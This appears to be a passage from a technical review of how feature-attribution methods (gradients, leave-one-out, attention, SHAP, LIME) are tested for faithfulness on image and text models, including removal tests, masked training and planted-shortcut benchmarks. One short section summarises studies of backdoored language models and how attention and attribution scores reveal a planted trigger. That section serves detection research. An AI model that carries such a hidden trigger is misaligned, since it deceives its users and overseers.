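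The nine scores tested are variants of five methods: the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and a beam search. None uses attention weights. Unsigned scores ignore whether a word counts for or against the label. At each step, the beam search tries masking each remaining word and keeps the ten most damaging sequences of masks to extend. The table gives RACU for RoBERTa-base.

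| RACU (%) | SST | SNLI | IMDB | Anemia | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 40.4 | 62.2 | 47.8 | 62.1 | 91.8 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 45.3 | 62.3 | 35.4 | 52.1 | 90.5 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 54.9 | 73.6 | 39.8 | 49.2 | 89.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | 113.5 | 77.3 | 161.8 | 115.8 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 186.6 | 130.7 | 165.2 | 193.4 |
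| Beam search | 187.3 | 205.2 | – | – | – |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the methods that use masking themselves (leave-one-out and beam search) are consistently the most faithful. The signed scores mostly support this. Among the unsigned scores, leave-one-out leads on SST and SNLI, but the plain gradient matches or beats it on the long texts (IMDB, Anemia and Diabetes) and on the bAbI stories. The gradient's lead is clear on Anemia, but the intervals overlap on IMDB. Redundancy may be the reason, since leave-one-out gives each mention of a disease a low score when a hospital note repeats it.

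Masking methods are also slow on long texts. Scoring the IMDB test reviews took 34 minutes with the gradient and 25 hours with leave-one-out. The beam search took almost 21 hours for 1,000 bAbI stories, compared with two minutes for the gradient, and wasn't feasible on the four datasets with the longest texts.

### Faithfulness, or a method that matches its test?

Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a mask token replaces a word, and the test measures how much performance changes when mask tokens replace several words. In a linear model the two would agree perfectly, as in the earlier example with black and grey pixels. Beam search directly optimises the quantity that the test measures, so its high score shows that the search works but is little evidence that its rankings would do well on any other test.

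It is reasonable for a method and its test to share a mask token when the model was trained on masked inputs. In an ordinary model, both may also pick up the model's accidental reaction to that token. Masked training removes most of that reaction, so it becomes meaningful to ask what the model would predict without a given word, and leave-one-out answers this exactly for single words. Someone who wants to know the effect of missing words should prefer a method that measures it. The gradient's results on long texts also show that sharing the mask doesn't guarantee a method the best score.

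The scores above 100% need more caution. On SST, Madsen and colleagues' figures imply that beam search brought accuracy down to about 25% on average across all levels of masking, where guessing would give about 50%, so the masks pushed the model toward wrong answers. That can be legitimate, as in the earlier review with "great acting" and a "dull plot". But a search over thousands of masks can also find combinations that happen to cause errors, much as an adversarial example does, and the RACU score doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Madsen and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide whether comparing signed with unsigned scores is fair.

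Leave-one-out with mask tokens might beat the gradient because it is more faithful or because the removal test uses the same mask. A removal test with a different replacement, such as random words, would help to tell which. If leave-one-out with mask tokens still beat the gradient in that test, the shared mask couldn't explain its lead.

Gradient methods scored higher here than under Recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues suggest one reason is that masked training may improve the gradients themselves by making the model robust to missing information, much as adversarial training did in Shah and colleagues' image networks. If so, part of the improvement comes from the new model and is not evidence about explanations of an ordinary one.

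### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar and colleagues question whether training the network again is necessary at all. Their method, MCal, leaves the network's weights alone and corrects missingness bias, the shift in predictions that the replacement value causes. It takes the list of class scores $z$ that the network produces and computes new ones:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

Suppose the network scores a brain scan 0 for "healthy" and 3 for "tumour". Blacking out some irrelevant patches changes the scores to 2 and 1, so the prediction becomes "healthy". If masking usually adds 2 to "healthy" and takes 2 from "tumour", subtracting 2 from "healthy" and adding 2 to "tumour" restores the original scores. MCal learns the table of numbers $W$ and the shift $b$ from pairs of complete and masked inputs, to make the corrected prediction on the masked input match the network's prediction on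 the complete one. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to learn. The optimisation cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and each fit that Sridhar and colleagues report took at most five seconds. They recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, because the bias grows with the share of the input that is missing.

They tested it on eight medical datasets: three sets of images with a vision transformer, two sets of exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (a decoder language model, which generates text from left to right), and three tables of patient data with decision trees. They compared it with several methods, including masked training, in which they fine-tuned each model on inputs with every patch or word masked with probability one half. After this training, the remaining bias, measured as the shift in predicted classes (0 is no bias), was 0.0007 on brain scans,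 0.027 on chest X-rays and 0.022 on tissue images. It was 0.17 and 0.15 on the two sets of exam questions. The difference can't be attributed to the architecture alone because the tasks also differ, and half the words of an exam question may be much less informative than half the patches of a scan.

Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often matched or beat masked training, though masked training did best on the brain scans. The comparison favours MCal somewhat because it has separate corrections covering every masking rate. Masked training hid each patch or word with probability one half, so most of its training inputs were missing about half their content. With only one correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than masked training.

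A low bias score isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. It compares only how often the model predicts each class, so a model that labelled masked scans at random, in the right proportions, would score 0. The training target has a related problem, because it is the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour and a change to "healthy" might be right. And because MCal's only input is the class scores, it can't distinguish a scan with a covered tumour from one with a visible tumour if the network gives both the same scores.

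On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency with the corrected model than with the original. Part of this gain comes directly from MCal's training. Sufficiency measures how well a model keeps its original prediction when most of the input is missing, and MCal trains the model to do this, so even random explanations should improve.

Sridhar and colleagues also applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model whose weights are not public, on selected exam questions. In one question about a patient's symptoms, the correction raised LIME's score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and lowered it for "suprapubic" (a location on the body). The new heatmap looks more medically sensible, which is evidence of plausibility, but they say its faithfulness needs further testing. MCal requires the model's class scores, which some commercial services don't provide.

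### The price of a testable model

Masked training avoids the mismatch in ROAR only if the developer deploys the model that trained on masks. Madsen and colleagues state that the developer has to plan for faithfulness before training and can't add it afterwards. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier could train a masked copy and test attribution methods on the copy, but, as with ROAR, it would be testing a different model from the one it uses.

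The model trained on masked inputs may well behave differently from the original. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", an ordinary classifier can rely on "great" alone. Masked training often hides "great", which teaches the model to use "liked", and it may go on using both words when both are visible. An explanation that credits both would then be faithful to the masked-trained model but wrong about the original. The reversal between LIME and Anchors on SNLI shows that even which method is best can depend on which of the two models is tested.

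A developer who is about to fine-tune a text classifier anyway needs only some extra training to use this approach, and the classifier lost at most about one point of accuracy in these studies. Extending the approach to decoder models takes more work because they usually have no mask token. Vafa and colleagues had to train GPT-2 to accept missing words, and Madsen and colleagues suggest either introducing a mask token during further training or telling the model in its instructions that some of the text is redacted. An instruction would leave the deployed model's weights unchanged, but the tester would still have to check that the model treats the redacted words as missing.

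## Tests in which the right explanation is known

The right explanation for an ordinary trained network is unknown, but researchers can build data in which a single part of each input determines the label. A network that predicts those labels accurately must have used that part, so a faithful attribution method should identify it. The test uses the kind of input the network was trained on and removes nothing from it, so unfamiliar inputs and masks that leak the label cannot distort the result.

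### Making sure there is only one answer

The explanation that a test treats as correct can easily be wrong. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a benchmark in which dogs and birds each had their own kind of background. The benchmark's creators had shown that a network could classify the pictures from the background alone, and they took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same pictures could also do well from the animal alone, so a heatmap that marks the animal might be right too. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which treats a foreground object that goes with the label as important, even though the background is enough to predict the label.

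In one test, researchers give photographs of two bird species new labels at random, so nothing in the original pictures predicts the label and any classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with the positive label. A classifier that gets 95% of the test photographs right must be using the watermark.

The correct explanation must also include places where the absence of a feature is informative. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify every image without a watermark there as negative. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution to any place where an artefact could have appeared, whichever class the image belongs to.

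### Shortcut words in real texts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted evidence in three real datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST2), whole film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted special tokens that occur nowhere else, and set the label by a rule. Adding these texts made each dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

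- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that token alone would be uninformative.

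Every BiLSTM and BERT model trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right on test texts that all contained the shortcut, while models trained only on the original data got 50%. When the shortcut is a single token, this convincingly shows that the models relied on it. The evidence is weaker when the shortcut is a token in context, because every test text contained the third token, so a model that ignored that token would also have scored 100%.

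Bastings and colleagues then measured the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked first, for the single-token rule, or in the top two, for the other rules. The table shows their figures averaged over the three datasets. A score of 0.50 for a two-token rule can mean that the method always finds one token and misses the other.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
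|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, gradient (norm) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| BiLSTM, input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| BiLSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| BERT, gradient (norm) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

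The gradient is nearly perfect on BERT and the worst of the four on the BiLSTM. Input times gradient does far better on the BiLSTM than on BERT, but even on the BiLSTM its success depends on the shortcut. In IMDB reviews, it always found the single token but scored only 0.35 on the token in context. Bastings and colleagues conclude that good performance in one setting may not hold for another model or a more complex shortcut. They recommend the norm of the gradient for BERT and simple combinations of words.

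Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm lowered the scores to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the ordered pair in SST2, integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the mask token as its reference input and 0.14 with the padding token. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small gaps mean little, but these differences are large.

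### Attention and the choice between "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues tested attention, which Bastings and colleagues did not, using a BiLSTM and attention layer modelled closely on Wiegreffe and Pinter's. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs.

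In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were random. In the first run with the informative articles at the start, attention fell only on them. Ten more runs did not reproduce this. In those runs, the informative articles made up 4.1% of the words and received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. A clean heatmap from one trained model is therefore weak evidence of what the next training run will give.

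This is stronger evidence against attention heatmaps than a low correlation with gradients, because the correct words are known. The likely cause is that the BiLSTM mixes information across positions, which also explained Jain and Wallace's results with swapped weights. In the first experiment, a review uses the same article throughout, so the BiLSTM can store which article it is in the hidden state at almost every position.

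The altered beer reviews are also an unusually hard case, because a single fact repeated in every sentence spreads more easily than one strong word. Under Recursive ROAR, attention in a BiLSTM clearly beat random masking on sentence pairs. Running Recursive ROAR on the altered reviews would show whether the two kinds of test really conflict or attention works better on some data.

### Artefacts, coloured blocks and toy birds

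In their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on a pair of similar bird species and one artefact: a watermark, blurring, added noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks reached 95% accuracy. In these, nearly all the attribution should fall where the artefact can appear. SHAP, which divides the prediction among the inputs by their average contribution to different combinations, came closest. It put 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. None of SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or LIME was reliable across artefacts.

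The methods were often better at finding a watermark that was present than at showing that a missing one had led to the negative label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example of the same problem. A network learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch and then misclassified a sheep without one. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because the error came from the patch's absence, which it could not highlight.

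Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use questions instead of artefacts to determine which part of a picture the attribution should highlight. Each computer-generated picture shows 3 to 10 solid shapes on a grey surface, and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns just one of them. The network they explain answers 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. They measure the share of the attribution that falls on the right object. They also take as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and measure the share of those pixels that fall on it.

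| Method | Share of attribution on the object | Share of top pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The network could use something outside the object, such as its shadow, so Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which only the object itself can answer. The best methods' scores barely changed. A more serious concern is that they tuned every method using the known answers, which a user with an ordinary network cannot do. Integrated gradients came second because it used a grey reference image. With a black one it scored 0.27, well below the plain gradient. Samek, a co-author, helped invent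 the top-scoring method, layer-wise relevance propagation, though its lead is large.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a newer benchmark with 50 invented bird species, each with a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Its software can draw any bird without one of these parts. Half of the training images had between zero and five parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. The drop in the class score when a part is removed serves as that part's true importance.

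This answer key is a careful leave-one-out test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the parts as if each acted separately. The table gives their results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (Chefer et al.) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – |
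| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Input times gradient | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Completeness combines several checks of whether a method marks the parts the network needs and leaves out the rest. Correctness is the rank correlation between the method's scores and the true importances, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. Class sensitivity tests whether the heatmap changes appropriately when it is computed for a different species, and guessing would give 0.5. This test doesn't apply to rollout, which is not class-specific.

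Rollout, which traces attention through the layers, has a correctness score of 0.76. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so it ranks the parts moderately well. It does about as well as relevance propagation, given that correctness changed by up to 0.03 when Hesse and colleagues retrained the transformer. Correctness was the weak point of every method they tested. Most could find the important parts but were poor at ranking them by importance.

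### Agreement and conflict with removal tests

Removal tests and tests with a known explanation agree fairly well about attention in vision transformers. Su and Luo's removal tests also put rollout above chance but behind relevance propagation, especially in scenes with two classes. Both kinds of test also show that Grad-CAM's quality depends on the network. Grad-CAM had the best overall score on VGG16, an older convolutional network, in the toy-bird benchmark, but came last in the coloured-block test. Its coarse maps probably contributed to that result, because the share of its top pixels that fell in the correct region rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when Arras and colleagues kept only questions about large objects.

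For text, the results agree only partly. LIME beat the gradient in most of DeYoung and colleagues' removal tests, and it also beat the gradient on Bastings and colleagues' BiLSTM, but not on their BERT. In earlier tests with Recursive ROAR, the best method also changed with the model and the task.

The sharpest conflict is with ROAR, where integrated gradients and guided backpropagation scored about as low as random pixels or lower. Arras and colleagues find both among the better methods and suspect that ROAR's retrained network differs too much from the original. That may be right, but the images also differ. Photographs contain redundant evidence that a retrained network can exploit, whereas only one block in each picture contains the answer to the question. Under ROAR, removing an accurately outlined object also leaves a shape that reveals the label, which lowers the method's score, while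 the block test has no such penalty. The version of integrated gradients that did well on the block images had also been tuned.

Removal tests can also miss faults that would show up if the maps were checked against a known right explanation. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, compare two heatmaps for one synthetic image, one of which also marks features that the network clearly doesn't use. Both maps get a deletion score of 0.118, and their insertion scores are nearly the same, at 0.986 for the map with the extra features and 0.981 for the other.

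### Planted triggers and grammar in language models

In recent work, researchers often plant a backdoor in a language model, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some attention heads in such models shift their attention to the trigger far more than in clean models, and that an attribution score based on integrated gradients shifts along with the attention. This shows that attention can reveal a planted cause. But the figures describe heads chosen because their attention shifts, and someone who averaged all the heads without knowing about the trigger might not see the shift.

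A feature with a high attribution score doesn't necessarily control the behavior being studied. *LLM Forensics* (2026) scores internal features of backdoored models by gradient times activation and then intervenes on them. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce the final French output, even though changing it does not control the backdoor.

The right explanation can also come from grammar instead of being planted. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use real sentences in which BERT, GPT-2 or LLaMA-3 has to choose between two forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are". They explain the difference between the model's scores for the two forms and measure how much of the explanation falls on the verb's subject. The sentences are natural, but the right explanation is less certain than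 a planted one. In "these old keys", the word "these" also shows that the subject is plural, so if a model used that word, a faithful explanation would score too low.

### Is planted evidence too easy?

The main objection to planted evidence is that a model that relies on one artificial token may behave differently from one that uses dozens of ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues' tokens never occur in normal text, and one or two of them determine the label. A method could find them easily and still fail on a review whose verdict depends on tone. Their results support this objection, because scores fell when the shortcut used two tokens instead of one.

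One reply is that real models use shortcuts too. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT largely ignores the text of an IMDB review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". *UNMASK* (2026) looked for shortcuts already present in MNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. When the two sentences shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 15 points on average. The probability fell for both BERT and RoBERTa in all three training runs. However, a heatmap can't highlight an overlap between sentences the way it highlights a single word, so natural shortcuts can be harder to display than planted ones.

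Zhou and colleagues also tested mixtures of planted and natural evidence by keeping some of the original labels. If 80% of the photographs keep their label, the bird alone allows at most 80% accuracy, and the watermark alone allows 100%. Above a starting accuracy of 50%, the watermark adds 50 points by itself and at least 20 once the bird is known. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points gained in total, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the credit under the rule that SHAP approximates. As the bird became more informative, SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as it should, but its attribution to the other artefacts did not, so even SHAP's scores often departed from that rule.

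*AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic benchmark, defends such tests more modestly by comparing them to laboratory checks before deployment. On this view, failing a test is more informative than passing it. If a method misses the only evidence available, there is little reason to trust it when the evidence is scattered, but a method that finds it still has to be tested on natural data.

Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train a copy that must use a known feature and check that the chosen method finds it. The feature should resemble whatever the developer is worried about. For example, a hospital that suspects its model relies on the scanner's date stamp should add a date stamp to the copy's training images, and should also check what the heatmap shows when the stamp is missing.

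## Why image and text studies reach different verdicts

Hooker and colleagues retrained image networks and found that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation identify important pixels no better than chance. Madsen and colleagues retrained text classifiers and found that gradient-based scores usually identify important words better than chance, although no method was best in every case. They write that their conclusion contradicts earlier work in computer vision.

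The gap is large even on a common scale. One can compute RACU, the text study's measure (0% is chance), from the accuracies Hooker and colleagues published, assuming that a network trained on blank images could only guess. The plain gradient scores about −3% on ImageNet and −17% on Birdsnap, but between 18% and 64% on the eight text datasets with RoBERTa.

Madsen and colleagues see a contradiction between their finding that the best method changes with the model and the task, and the very consistent results that Hooker and colleagues reported. But Hooker and colleagues tested only ResNet-50, so they could not have seen differences between models. The best method in their study did change with the dataset. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad worked best with plain gradients on ImageNet and Food 101, and with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap.

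### The two designs side by side

| | Images (Hooker and colleagues) | Text (Madsen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of removal | Pixel | Token |
| Inputs per example | About 50,000 | 16 to 2,267 on average, depending on the dataset |
| Replacement value | Average colour | Mask token |
| Retrained model | ResNet-50, from scratch | BiLSTM, from scratch; RoBERTa-base, pretrained and then fine-tuned |
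| Scoring | Once, on the original network | Again after every 10% |
| Sign of the gradient | Kept, with squared versions as an extra | Dropped |
| Controls | Random pixels and an edge filter | Random tokens |
| Attention weights | None | BiLSTM only |

The studies probably reach different verdicts mainly because they treat the sign of a score differently. Squaring scores before ranking them gives the same order as dropping their signs, and when Hooker and colleagues squared the three basic methods, all three did slightly better than random. With 90% of the pixels removed, squaring improved guided backpropagation by 8.4 points. The text study ranked words by the norm of the gradient, which has no sign. Unsigned gradients therefore beat chance in both fields, and the remaining disagreement is about by how much.

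Even that agreement is uncertain, because Shah and colleagues also ignored the sign and still got poor results for gradients on photographs. In Madsen's later test on film-review sentences, keeping the sign was enough to make input times gradient score below chance.

Madsen and colleagues isolated the effect of repeated scoring by also running plain ROAR, which scores the words only once, on the same texts and models. The difference was clearest on the Diabetes notes, where the gradient and input times gradient passed only with recomputed scores. For RoBERTa, the same was true of integrated gradients. Madsen and colleagues single out this dataset for its length and repetition, so repeated scoring is unlikely to explain most of the positive results on short texts.

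How often the tester recomputes the scores also matters. When Madsen and colleagues masked the Diabetes notes one token at a time using integrated gradients, RoBERTa's performance fell to 55% after 10 tokens. When they masked about 51 tokens in a single step, performance was still 65%.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation either, because the BiLSTM started from random word vectors on the bAbI stories, and all nine of its gradient-based scores were clearly above chance. The number of inputs doesn't fully explain the difference either. The Diabetes and Anemia notes both average more than 2,200 tokens, yet the BiLSTM's gradient scored 57.4% on Diabetes and 1.0% on Anemia.

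Researchers in both fields have run tests that varied only the replacement value. This changed the accuracy of retrained models in Rong and colleagues' image tests but made little difference to text models that had been trained with masks.

The difference between pixels and words is harder to isolate because several other differences come with it. A single pixel carries little meaning and can mostly be predicted from its neighbours, while a single word such as "dull" can determine a label. Consistent with this, the largest drop in performance on text tended to come within the first 10 or 20% of the words. On images, gradients fell further behind random pixel selection as more of the image was removed. Removing one random block lowered performance far more than removing scattered pixels, so the size of the unit matters even within images. A fair comparison would use units that carry similar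 amounts of information, but neither study does this.

### Repeated scoring on images

No one appears to have published a test that removes pixels, retrains an image network, recomputes the scores and repeats. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scored every CIFAR-10 image on one trained network and used those scores for all nine levels of removal.

Hooker and colleagues say that their experiments were too large for them to recompute the scores, and that the results show recomputing is unnecessary for deep networks. The second claim is hard to support because they didn't try recomputing, and the Diabetes result is a counterexample from two other deep networks.

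Each new round of scoring on ImageNet would take about 32 million gradient computations per network, because the training set has 1.28 million images and integrated gradients with 25 steps needs 25 gradients for each. CIFAR-10 is small enough to make the experiment practical. Rescoring might raise the gradient's score considerably, since photographs contain so much redundant evidence, but it might also do little, because even a 10% step removes about 5,000 pixels from an ImageNet image before the next scoring.

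### Retraining and attention in vision transformers

Madsen and colleagues left out RoBERTa's attention because there is no agreed way to combine its many heads into one score. The image study used ResNet-50, which has no attention weights. Neither study therefore includes a retraining test of transformer attention, which is the result most people would want.

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) score image patches by their Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP approximates. Estimating these values by sampling took more than 100,000 runs of the model per image, so they trained a second transformer to predict them in one run.

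The study removes patches by masking them in every attention layer. It found that a vision transformer needs training with random masks to handle the gaps properly. For an existing classifier, it therefore fine-tunes a copy to reproduce the original's predictions from a random selection of patches. This is close to masked fine-tuning for text and has the same drawback, since the scores then describe the copy rather than the original.

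Covert and colleagues compared their Shapley value scores with attention rollout, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and other methods on three image datasets, using several tests including ROAR. They report that their method did best overall, although it was trained on images with patches removed, which favours it in removal tests. This ranking doesn't establish whether the other methods beat random patch selection, because a method can do worse than Shapley values and still beat random patches comfortably.

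A vision transformer would make the fairest comparison with text. A standard one takes 196 patches as input, and IMDB reviews in Madsen and colleagues' data average 181 tokens. Both kinds of model can start from pretraining and accept masks. Running Recursive ROAR on the two, with the same unsigned scores and random patches or tokens as the control, would remove most of the differences in the table. Few people have tried this, perhaps partly because vision transformers already handle missing patches fairly well. Jain and colleagues note how much compute ROAR requires and ask whether retraining is always necessary.

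### A control for text that knows nothing about the model

The edge filter in the image study uses the picture but not the network. A similar control for text might rank rare words above common ones, or content words above words like "the" and "was". In "the film was painfully dull", such a control would remove "film", "painfully" and "dull" first. No removal test on text appears to include such a control.

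Omitting a simple baseline probably matters more for text than for images. On ImageNet, ranking pixels with an edge filter did slightly worse than ranking them at random, so adding that baseline didn't make the test harder to pass. On film reviews, ranking content words first would almost certainly beat a random ranking, because it wouldn't remove function words such as "the". Some of the attribution methods that beat random words may therefore do little more than separate content words from function words.

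*An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) also compares its attribution methods only with random scores, but one of its results shows how much a better control might achieve. The study explained the predictions of two classifiers, trained on different collections of reviews, on the same texts and measured how many of the top 20% of tokens they shared.

| Scores | Shared top tokens, range over six pairs of datasets |
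|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.27 to 0.42 |
| Attention | 0.41 to 0.57 |
| Input times gradient | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 to 0.69 |

Integrated gradients highlights about two thirds of the same words when applied to a classifier trained on other data. Much of this overlap may be legitimate, because a word like "dull" is useful evidence for both classifiers. But most of the highlighted words could then be predicted without access to the model being explained. A test of whether a heatmap is faithful to one particular model has to be based on the remaining third.

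### Does the top input support the prediction?

The tests so far differ so much between images and text that it is worth looking at one test that covers both. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, ask whether the input with the largest weight pushes the prediction in the direction that the weight implies. Let $w$ be the largest weight in absolute value and $i$ the input that has it. Removing that input changes the model's confidence in its predicted class $c$ by

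$$\Delta C = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

If $w$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, the explanation is a violation. Attention weights are never negative, so for attention, a violation occurs when removing the most-attended input makes the model more confident.

One of their examples is a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model classifies as negative. Suppose its confidence is 0.90, and that it falls to 0.70 without "horrible" and rises to 0.95 without "good" (invented numbers). A heatmap passes if it gives the largest positive weight to "horrible" and fails if it gives that weight to "good", even though "good" does affect the output.

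Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets covering six tasks: sentiment, news topics, duplicate questions, whether one sentence follows from another, questions about short stories, and questions about images. For text they used an LSTM or a convolutional network with one of two kinds of attention. For images they used two older attention models and two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. They removed inputs in three ways (cutting them out, setting their attention to zero, or replacing them with a mask token or a vector of zeros) and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of violations.

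| Method | Models without transformers (text and images) | Transformers (images with questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention times value-vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention times its gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Input times gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Relevance propagation, last layer | – | 46.1 |
| Attention rollout | – | 43.4 |
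| Relevance propagation with gradients, all layers | – | 26.5 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | – | 21.2 |

In the simpler models, raw attention does better than random but much worse than any method that uses gradients. In the transformers, raw attention, rollout, integrated gradients, and input times gradient are all barely distinguishable from random. Only the methods that multiply attention or relevance by the gradient of the attention weights do clearly better.

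The right-hand column changes the architecture as well as adding images, so it doesn't by itself show that images are harder than text. On BUTD, an image-question model without a transformer, integrated gradients had only 4% violations, compared with 23% on one of the convolutional text models, so images alone don't cause its failure on transformers. Liu and colleagues also added layers to their text models and found that violations rose with depth for almost every method. But raw attention had about 40% violations on BUTD too, so the image-question task seems to be part of the problem for attention.

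The usual tests don't detect this failure. On the transformers, raw attention scores slightly better on comprehensiveness than attention times its gradient in the last layer (0.136 against 0.127), but has far more violations. Liu and colleagues think averaging over many removed inputs hides a wrong sign on the top input.

They attribute attention's failure to its lack of a sign, and tested this by multiplying attention by only part of the gradient:

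| Violations (%) | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| With the sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| With the size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| With both | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The sign helps on all three datasets, but the size of the gradient helps at least as much, even though it leaves every score positive. Attention's inability to mark evidence against a label is therefore only part of the problem. Attention also gives its largest weight to the wrong input fairly often.

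The test counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small, and this weakness matters most for the transformers. If removing one region of an image hardly changes the answer, confidence is about as likely to rise as to fall, and a method will have a violation rate near 50% even if nothing it highlights suppresses the prediction. A rate of 45% may therefore mean that the most-attended region barely matters, rather than that it suppresses the prediction. Reporting the size of the changes along with their sign would distinguish between the two. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that changes in confidence after a removal are an imperfect measure, so they averaged over three kinds of removal.

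Attention weights are not defined as a measure of support for a label, but people usually read a bright region on a heatmap as a reason for the answer. The test measures how often that reading is wrong.

### Attention in newer vision-language models

VisualBERT and LXMERT choose an answer from a fixed list. Newer vision-language models write their answers one token at a time, so each token can have its own heatmap over the image. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such heatmaps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model.

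Gong and colleagues' method measures how much each image patch adds directly to the score of the generated token. It multiplies each attention weight by the vector that the head passes on, converts the result into a token score, and adds up the scores across all heads and layers. It needs no extra run of the model, but it ignores any effect a patch has on the answer through other tokens. They concede that methods based on gradients or removal may be more faithful.

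Researchers deleted the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 captioned photographs, or added those pixels back to a blank image, and measured the log-probability of the model's original output. They scaled this log-probability so that the full image scores 100 and the blank image scores 0.

| Method | Deletion, 5% (lower is better) | Deletion, 30% | Insertion, 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 28.0 |
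| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | 16.0 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 38.4 |
| Relevance propagation | 76.4 | 52.9 | 45.7 |
| Gong and colleagues' method | 71.0 | 50.3 | 45.2 |

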